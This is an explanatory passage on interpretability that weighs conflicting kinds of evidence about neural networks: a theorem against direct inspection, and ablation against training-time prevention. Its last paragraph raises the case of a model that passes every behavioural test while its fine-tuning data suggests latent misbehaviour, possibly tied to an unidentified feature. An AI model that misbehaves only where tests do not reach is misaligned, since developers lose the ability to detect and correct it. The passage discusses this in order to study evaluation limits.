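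The accounts can also conflict. Morwani and colleagues' theorem would predict 56 frequencies if applied directly to a transformer, but inspection found five. In such cases, inspection should take precedence because it is direct evidence about the network. The conflict was still useful because it led researchers to ask which part of the architecture reduced the number of frequencies.

Other conflicts are only apparent. For example, switching off the cat units in a trained classifier might damage its performance, while preventing them from forming during training might improve it. Both results can hold because a network that never had such units can learn to do without them. Engineers can use the first result to learn what this network depends on and the second to decide how to train the next one.

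Predictions about untested situations are harder to reconcile. Suppose a developer finds bad answers in a model's fine-tuning data, but the toxic persona feature is inactive and the model passes every behavioural test. The bad answers are a reason to expect misbehaviour, but the inactive feature is evidence against it. The feature might be inactive because the model is fine, or because the misbehaviour depends on an unidentified feature. Nobody yet knows how often each kind of evidence is wrong about large models, so the developer has no principled way to weigh one against the other.
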